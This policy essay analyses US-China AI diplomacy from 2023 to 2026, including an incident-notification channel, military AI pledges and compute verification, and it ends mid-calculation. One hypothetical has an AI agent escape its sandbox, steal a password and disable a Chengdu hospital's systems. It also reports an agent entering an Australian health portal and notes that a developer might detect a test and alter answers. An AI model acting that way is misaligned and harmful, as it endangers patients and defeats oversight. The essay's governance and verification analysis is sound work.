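Until 2026, the two governments had made each other only one promise that limited what either could do with AI, and it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Otherwise, they had only signed declarations alongside many other countries or agreed to talk.

### Declarations and first talks, 2023 to 2025

At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that international cooperation was the best way to address such risks. The declaration required nothing specific, but it led to more summits and to an international scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. In May 2024, China took part in a ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign the more detailed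 statement issued there.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would talk directly about AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed technical risks and global governance, according to the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a mismatch between the delegations. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated AI as a matter of national security and technology governance. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the agencies that usually negotiate on AI had supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks, like earlier climate talks, partly as a way to steady the wider relationship.

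In Geneva, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round followed. Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military uses, so each government could support the other's text without giving anything up.

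In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so that promise probably required little change from them. It also doesn't define "control" or include a means of verification. But each government included it in its own written account of the meeting, which makes it firmer than some of what came later.

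In February 2025, China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That July, the American AI Action Plan told officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, so the proposal had little chance of winning American support. President Xi Jinping repeated it at a summit in South Korea that autumn. In July 2026, he opened a conference in Shanghai with a call for a "just and equitable system" of AI governance, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026).

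### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted direct talks. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Guo gave no date or agenda. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs using AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The same concern was behind the protocol that Treasury Secretary Bessent promised that month.

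American and Chinese accounts of a summit often differ. In May the White House claimed that China would buy more than $17 billion of American farm goods a year, which Beijing did not confirm. Gabriel Wildau, an analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, considered such differences minor, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). They may be minor for soybeans, because customs figures will eventually show how much China bought. A promise about military software is much harder to check, so it matters more whether both governments have written it down.

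Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He also wanted a shared view of goals and threats. China's state news agency called the talks candid and constructive but said little about AI, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). Infostart adds, citing Reuters, that the two men did not discuss American export controls on AI chips. Leaving out the most contentious subject probably made it easier to agree on a notification channel.

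Trump gave little sign of wanting more than that. On 24 September, the morning of his talks with Xi in Washington, he wrote that AI would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), as quoted in KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

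Xi was publicly warmer towards cooperation. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI must stay under human control. Asking the United States not to guard against China is also a polite way of asking it to lift the chip controls.

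### One agreement with two names

At the summit, the governments made two short commitments: one to a dialogue and one to an incident channel. The White House published its version in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it at length. The Straits Times quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version.

| | American text | Chinese text |
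|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next session** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology, which is unusual and suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. Neither defines an incident, specifies who must report one, or sets a deadline for opening the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. CCTV nevertheless described the result as an upgrade from an agreement in principle to a regular, institutional mechanism. That goes further than either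 text, since a promise to establish a channel is still an agreement in principle.

The fact sheet also says the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Tulsa Today's reprint of its main points, *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing's response was more guarded. CNA reported in *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) that the Foreign Ministry "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term. Chinese officials, however, have continued to use 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

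The difference in names matters little for now, but either government could later use it as an excuse not to report an incident. If "superintelligence" is read in the researchers' older sense, a channel for superintelligence incidents would not cover today's agents. A sentence defining the covered systems would prevent this.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two talked for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

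The official Chinese account is Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and 超级智能, a literal translation of "super intelligence", whereas Xi refers to AI. Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports Xi's call in English.

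Xinhua's account attributes the remarks on AI to each leader separately. The only new agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and it does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* interprets the account as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, which is generous.

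What is known about the agreement on military AI comes from Bessent's interview with CNBC the next day. The Straits Times quotes him as saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second limit is much looser. It would allow a ship's gun to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since that is hardly a major operation, while the first would forbid it because firing is a military decision.

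"Involved" could also mean as little as a commander taking ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agrees with the two leaders' aim. But he told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

An incident that CCTV recounts from CNN shows that human involvement is valuable but can be a weak safeguard. An American intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo, making it appear that the ship was carrying nuclear material. No one stopped the mistake until US forces were preparing to board the ship, when an officer looked at the report again and found that AI had helped to write it.

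There is no written statement of the agreement. The closest China has come to confirming it is Xi's call for human control, which was about AI in general. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments had put it in writing. An American official who wanted to hold China to the broader promise could cite only the US government's account of it.

Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in his speech to the APEC summit. He said the United States would not allow anything that stifled AI, which he called "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a report in the Brazilian magazine Veja, contrasts this with Xi's emphasis on cooperation and preventing risks. The two positions differ more on institutions than on substance. Trump has objected to international bodies that make rules, and that objection doesn't cover a telephone line between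 two governments.

Another unconfirmed claim is that the two governments have agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase does not appear in the September texts on the dialogue and the channel or in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen. Trump had also said in September that he wanted to leave AI where it was.

### Whether the dialogue and the channel are running

The two governments set the next dialogue session for 27 November, eight days after the summit. As of 4 December, there is no confirmation that it took place. The Korea Times interpreted the promised exchange "by November" as the Shenzhen summit itself, so Washington could in theory count the leaders' conversation as meeting the deadline. Their conversation would be a poor substitute for the agenda Bessent described on 10 November, which included comparing methods for testing models and keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of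 the technology. He also warned that both countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Experts told VOA that it would be enough for the two sides to use the session to exchange some information about recent incidents and safety practices. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it could do about them within its own system.

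The evidence on the incident channel is mixed, but most of it suggests the channel was not yet working in November. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that as far as he knew it had started operating. A month later, Bessent still described creating a direct channel as one of the plans for the dialogue and did not say whether it was operational, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja reported that the details were due to be settled in the following days.

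Rudd and Bessent may have meant different things by "channel". He Lifeng and Bessent can already phone each other, which could count as one. A fuller working channel would include published contact points, duty staff and agreement on what to report, and neither government has announced these. The obvious occasion to announce them would be the G20 summit in Florida in December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

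### What an incident channel needs

A government can only pass on what it knows, so the channel depends first on domestic reporting rules. In the United States, these are state laws. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and New York's 72-hour rule takes effect in January 2027. A company could obey both laws without the Treasury learning of the incident. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. But those rules mainly cover the victims of an incident, and a laboratory whose agent has broken into someone else's system may not consider itself a victim.

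Even a strict duty to disclose doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. An agent entered an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI found out during a review in August and emailed the Australians on 10 September, CCTV reports. Notification took nearly three months even between friendly countries, with no rivalry to discourage disclosure.

The two governments also need a threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The channel is well suited to reporting accidents. It could also carry warnings about criminals or terrorists, since both governments want to stop them, but neither would report its own cyber operation. Sisson thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Technical staff could receive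 reports of less serious break-ins and decide whether to alert more senior officials.

Each side needs engineers on duty at all hours who can understand a technical message, translators who know the vocabulary, and someone with the authority to order a company to shut a system down. In winter, 2 p.m. in Washington is 3 a.m. in Beijing, and neither the Treasury secretary nor a vice premier can be expected to handle technical messages at that hour. Diplomats led the earlier Geneva talks, and finance and trade officials lead the new dialogue, so technical agencies have led neither.

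The last requirement is to protect secrets, which Paul Triolo thinks the channel must do to survive. A notice that an unreleased model has escaped reveals that the model exists and roughly what it can do, and may also reveal a software flaw that the sender's intelligence service has been using. Companies will be reluctant to tell their government anything that might reach a rival or lead the rival to impose sanctions. The two sides could limit a first message to the time, the affected addresses and the way to block the agent, and promise not to use this information for any other purpose. That promise would be hard to enforce, so officials would probably start by sharing very little.

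### An escaped agent and a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Monday in January. The agent escapes its sandbox, steals a password from a software supplier and, at 2 p.m. in Washington, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. At 8 p.m., which is 9 a.m. on Tuesday in China, the hospital's systems for patient records and operating schedules stop working, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

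By 10 a.m. the hospital has told the Chinese authorities, and investigators soon trace the traffic to servers in Virginia. They can see that an American system did this but not why. Criminals or an intelligence service could be responsible, or the system may have acted without anyone directing it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that rivals who deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

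The threshold for sending a message determines how useful it can be. If unauthorised access is enough, as Triolo suggests, an attentive company and government could warn Beijing in the early afternoon, giving the hospital a few hours to disconnect its network. If only serious harm counts, as Kyle Chan expects, the first message would come after the ambulances have turned round, too late to be a warning, though it could still help to stop the agent and calm the investigators. But the lower threshold would produce far more messages, most of them about break-ins that harmed nobody, and officials might stop paying attention.

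A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also say that it was an accident, so Chinese investigators have to judge how much the message is worth. Suppose they start out thinking that an attack and an accident are equally likely. They believe that after an accident Washington would send an early warning 60% of the time, because companies often notice late, and that after an attack it would send a false warning 10% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. If a warning arrives, the chance that the incident was an attack falls to

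(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 14%.

If no warning arrives, the chance rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 69%.

The warning is very reassuring, but only because investigators think an attacker would rarely send one. They have more reason to think so if the message includes instructions that stop the agent, since an attacker would be ending its own operation. Such a message is a costly signal in Glaser's sense. However, once both sides expect the channel to work, silence looks more suspicious, even if the only reason for it is that an engineer in California hasn't checked the logs. Governments that open a channel without requiring companies to monitor their agents could therefore make some crises worse.

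The case is harder if the agent runs on an open-weight model. An unknown person in a third country may have downloaded the model, and neither government would have anything to report. The US government could truthfully say it knew nothing, but the Chinese government would have no good way to check.

### The Moscow hotline and the unanswered phones

People who compare the AI channel to a "red telephone" mean the Moscow–Washington hotline, which was never a telephone. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Geneva to set up an encrypted telegraph link, which opened that August. Written messages gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. Operators at both ends tested the link every hour so that they could find faults before a crisis.

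One early use of the hotline resembles the hospital case. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Premier Kosygin that they were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. After an AI accident, a president might know less than Johnson did about his aircraft's location and orders.

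The hotline did not require either government to send anything. Two later agreements do require notice, which makes them better models for the AI channel. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 only after Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. Governments then adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. The United States and China both belong to it, so they have already accepted for nuclear accidents the kind of duty that their AI agreement lacks.

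The two governments' record with crisis lines is discouraging. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials didn't take the US ambassador's calls for hours. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct line. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had used such lines, the phone rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart and Beijing refused.

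The equipment worked in these cases. Chinese officials may have needed instructions from above before speaking, and Beijing has also withdrawn military contact when relations were bad. In August 2022, it cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Xi's attitude may be changing. In September 2026, he called for regular dialogue between the two militaries to prevent crises, according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). An AI channel run by engineers might be less sensitive than one between generals.

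But the AI dialogue is politically vulnerable because China's Commerce Ministry considers it part of the mechanism for trade talks. Ng reports that the current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, Beijing or Washington might suspend the AI talks along with everything else, just as mistrust is increasing. A separate agreement to keep the channel open whatever happens to tariffs would reduce this risk without requiring either government to share anything more.

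### What the United Nations adds

A line between Washington and Beijing does not include other countries. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, nevertheless claims that the bilateral dialogue has a "global public" character because its results will benefit everyone. Preventing an accident would benefit everyone, but warnings sent over the line are a club good, so a hospital in Nairobi would receive one only if someone chose to pass it on.

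Two United Nations bodies include the countries left out of agreements between the United States and China. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 independent experts are to summarise the evidence on AI each year without telling governments what to do. This could give Beijing and Washington a description of the risks that neither wrote, which may be useful when each suspects the other's warnings are self-serving. The dialogue, whose first full session is planned for Geneva in July 2026, lets smaller countries raise problems while both powers are present, but it cannot make binding rules. China has supported the process and used the launch to call for "sovereign equality" in AI governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*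 (2025). In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's membership by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Neither body handles urgent notifications, so an Australian official who wants to know why an AI agent is inside a government server still has to wait for an email from the company.

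## Which measures can be shared, and how they could be checked

Bessent wanted the November talks to compare how each country tests its models. A security official in Washington could object even to that, because learning how to test for a dangerous ability may also teach a laboratory something about how to produce it. Joint safety work could also expose secrets or let a rival tamper with shared software. These objections are stronger for some measures than for others.

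### Four risks of helping a rival

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe four ways in which cooperation on safety could backfire:

- It could make the most capable AI systems more capable still.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology.
- It could give somebody an opening to do harm.

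A discovery that improved every model equally would bring dangerous abilities sooner without changing the American lead. Explaining an old American technique might help Chinese laboratories catch up, although it would not advance the frontier.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these criteria to four areas of research. The first is verification, which covers ways to confirm what a developer says about its AI, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. They think this work rarely makes anyone's models stronger, because a check only confirms what the developer has already claimed. But it has other risks, because engineers who design a check to run inside a chip need to understand the chip in detail, and a partner could secretly build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. As a remedy, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

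Bucknall and colleagues use "protocols" to mean written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These mostly record what both sides already know, so writing them together reveals little. The danger is more political. International trade rules push countries towards international standards, and Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations have got standards that suit them approved by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and that Chinese actors can then enforce those standards on foreign companies in China. They regard this as an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

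Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, is riskier. A partner could use it to build stronger models or hide a back door in it. But two states that share a cluster can see what happens on it, so neither is likely to use it to gain a large lead unnoticed.

Evaluations vary in how much sensitive information they reveal. A test for biased answers reveals nothing about national security, but a test of whether a model can attack a power grid may reveal a good deal about the grid. Testers also try to get the best performance out of a model, and their techniques can improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

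Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are less challenging for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, although they would not rule out work on any of the four. They did not try to measure the benefits, so their ranking can't show which work is most worth doing. A protocol may be safe to share because it contains only what a competent laboratory already knows.

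### Three cases

Applying their criteria to three things that the United States might share with China gives very different answers:

| | Written testing procedure | Questions about biological weapons | Method for making a model follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Makes AI more capable** | Hardly | A little, by giving developers a score to aim at | Yes |
| **Helps a rival catch up** | Hardly | Possibly | Yes, if the rival lacks the method |
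| **Exposes other secrets** | Not if it leaves out specific tactics | Yes | Probably not |
| **Gives an opening for harm** | Very little | Yes, if the questions leak | Yes, since the model may also follow harmful instructions |

The written procedure might set the rules for comparing people who use a model with people who have only the internet, such as how many take part and who judges the results. In the Foreign Affairs article that QOSHE reproduces, Christina Knight and Scott Singer recommend that the two countries discuss how to run such experiments safely, including how to choose a harmless task to stand in for a dangerous one. Under their proposal, the prompts that experts use to get help from the model would stay secret.

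The questions about biological weapons are the hardest to share, but the two countries could still compare results. The owner of the questions could run them in a sealed computing environment and release only the score. Bucknall and colleagues report that early experiments suggest such environments can protect the test data. But a Chinese developer would have to put its model into an environment that Americans had built, or Americans would have to trust one in China. Each country could more simply write its own questions and follow the same procedure, although the scores would be harder to compare.

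Developers usually train models to follow instructions by using people's ratings of their answers. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points out that the same training can make a model respect freedom and equality or repeat Communist Party ideology. The problem is subtler with research into how models work internally, which is mainly meant to give evidence that a model is safe but has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

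Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. This is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can measure safety so precisely. The acceptable ratio also depends on the gap between the two countries, since a 2% gain in capability matters more if the rival is close behind.

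### A lock for nuclear weapons

RAND's precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code, such as a rogue officer or a thief, from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions of the lock were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about weapons. The Americans could explain what the lock did and roughly how to build one without sharing their own codes or warhead designs. The Soviet Union could then make its own locks, so it didn't have to trust an American device inside a Soviet bomb.

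Some AI safety measures resemble the lock on a bomb, which restricts the bomb's use without making it more powerful. An American laboratory could explain how it requires two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, without revealing the weights or the employees' passwords. It could also describe a system that halts an agent when the agent tries to contact an outside network. But much of AI safety consists of changing how the model itself behaves, which could also make the model more capable. The lock is therefore a much better precedent for sharing access controls and shutdown procedures than for sharing training methods.

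RAND reports that American officials decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. More reliable AI could similarly tempt the Chinese armed forces to use it where a remaining fault might start a crisis. It could tempt the American armed forces in the same way, even if China shared nothing with the United States.

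RAND prefers less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so Americans might learn from Chinese experience. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important.

Bucknall and colleagues are less cautious and think rivals can also work together on verification technology. There is some historical support for their view. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site, to compare ways of checking a treaty that limited the size of underground tests. Neither team had to explain how to build the bomb. Their governments had signed the treaty in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990, after the experiment.

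RAND also concludes from the locks that sharing is easier when experts already know each other, as American and Soviet experts did. A lack of earlier contact made it harder to help China and Pakistan, even when circumstances favoured sharing. This is a reason to keep technical meetings going even while there is little to agree on.

### Joint standards or safety in parallel

Knight and Singer want the two countries to establish common safety baselines and best practices. They compare this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but follow shared safety standards. Washington and Beijing would agree on a short list of severe dangers and how to test for them, but would not share the results. They could also discuss safeguards outside a model, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do, but not anything that requires access to the model's inner workings.

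A common standard lets each side understand what the other has done. When a Chinese laboratory says that its model passed a test for virus design, American scientists will learn much more if they know how many people took part and what counted as a pass. A standard also makes it harder for companies to lower their safety requirements and claim that foreign competitors do the same.

Knight and Singer also cite the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and tightened its rules on gene editing, which on paper now largely match those in Europe and North America. The case shows Beijing will sometimes accept foreign norms in a sensitive field. But China wrote its own rules in response to a scandal, and no foreign government inspected its laboratories, so the case is at least as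 good evidence for parallel action as for joint standards.

The comparison with aviation also has limits. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and they don't always wait for one another. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did. Neither country has given the other's AI safety institute anything like an aviation regulator's authority. AI models might also change before the two countries finished negotiating a joint standard.

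Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each government makes AI safer because it thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two sides exchange information about new threats and ways to detect them but don't have to adopt the same rules. The United States could teach China about testing for dangerous abilities and learn from China's experience with registering models and writing technical standards.

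Parallel action requires less trust. Sheehan thinks American officials can tell from a long conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. He doesn't expect them to believe Chinese promises, but he thinks what they learn is useful evidence when combined with an analysis of China's interests. Without such conversations, each government will probably assume that the other is ignoring safety to win. Parallel action can also survive a trade war, since neither side's precautions depend on the other's.

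The weakness of Sheehan's approach is that self-interest leads states to spend too little on protecting outsiders, as the earlier examples of public goods showed. Conversations can show that Chinese officials understand a risk, but not that a company in Hangzhou has spent money to reduce it. Sheehan admits that his approach might not be enough if the technology develops badly.

He also says that Washington must not let China trade more safety for weaker chip controls, and should walk away if Beijing only wants to bargain. He argues that a half-hearted concession would not produce good safety work. This is persuasive for research, which depends on people who care about the problem, but less so for a simple duty that even a reluctant government could enforce, such as reporting an escaped agent within a day. Ruling out all bargaining would also rule out agreements that neither side would accept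 without something in return.

In practice the two routes overlap, since both would begin by comparing testing methods and neither needs a treaty. GCSP argues that international rules for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew out of narrow, practical measures. Parallel action looks like the better start because either government can begin at once. Joint standards are most useful where the two governments need to compare results. Neither route covers cases where a government needs proof that its rival has stopped an activity.

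### What an inspector could observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. An inspector has to confirm that a state used its declared computing power as it said it did, and that it has no large amount of undeclared computing power. The study, a RAND working paper, draws on 18 interviews with experts and covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

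Declared data centres are the easiest things to observe. The state gives the location and the number of chips, and inspectors can look at satellite images or visit to count the chips by comparing serial numbers with sales records. Inspectors can still be deceived during a visit. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), the men allegedly used non-working replicas with false serial-number stickers in place of servers that were already gone, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Their paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends that inspectors check people's credentials and test whether the machines work.

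Inspectors can also check a chip's location from a distance by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least

(2 × 3,800) ÷ 300 ≈ 25 milliseconds

to answer a server in Singapore. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shanghai. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, since otherwise a different machine in Singapore could answer for it.

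Records of a training run could show what the chips did. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. An inspector could choose one interval at random, repeat the calculations between two saved copies, and see whether the result matches. The inspector would also add up the declared work. Suppose 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran for 100 days at 40% of full speed. They would have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations:

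10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵.

If the developer's records account for only 2 × 10²⁵, it has to explain the rest.

Finally, a trusted third party could test the finished model. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could help the two countries discuss risk management, and the institute might also be acceptable as a tester. But the tester needs to know that the model it tests is the one the developer will use. Testing only public products is also not enough. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise a test and change the answers, or keep its most dangerous system private.

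### What is ready and what needs research

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres | Established | Intrusive, and an owner can stage a fake |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed | Depends on who knows and whether they talk |
| Satellite images | In use | May miss smaller sites |
| Timing a chip's replies | About a year | Shows where a chip is but not what it does |
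| Repeating part of a training run | Needs research | A developer may design data or code to fool the test |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Needs research | Inspectors must show that no other work took place |
| Power sensors | Needs research | Small violations may fit within the margin of error |
| Records kept by the chips themselves | Needs research | Both sides must trust the chip's maker |

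Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the US Commerce Department could introduce in about a year, and rated ten for maturity, effectiveness and intrusiveness. Six of the methods are for finding where chips are. They gave a high effectiveness rating to visits, timed replies and surprise requests to return a chip, a medium rating to the two kinds of video inspection, and a low rating to paperwork. Of the two methods for finding out what a customer does with the chips, they rated one medium for effectiveness and the other low.

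The difference between the two groups matters because export controls are mainly about where chips go, whereas a safety agreement is mainly about what the chips are used for. These methods also depend on American companies selling the chips, so they would be much less useful for chips that China makes itself.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. These need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. An engineer in either country might go to prison for speaking to an inspector from the other. The remaining three rely on the chips or on devices attached to them, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade these checks until researchers make substantial progress.

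Scher and Thiergart (2024) are somewhat more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They agree that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. The problem then becomes political rather than technical, because each government would have to let the other's inspectors in.

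Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that states could monitor declared sites and track new chips, partly because so few companies make the most advanced ones. They are less confident about finding chips that already exist. They cite Epoch AI's finding that researchers could locate only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although that search covered only large, visible sites. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

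Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 chips would reach the common frontier threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days at full speed. A site near the limit of detection could therefore train a model that meets the threshold within a year. As training methods improve, even smaller sites will be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, so legal and political obstacles would make the task harder still.

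None of these methods does much about a model that is already public. Someone can run an open-weight model on a few chips, far below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider.

### When cheating pays

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation. Suppose a state gets 0 by keeping an agreement, gains 5 by cheating undetected, and ends up with −20 if the other side catches it. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

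5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5 − 25*p*.

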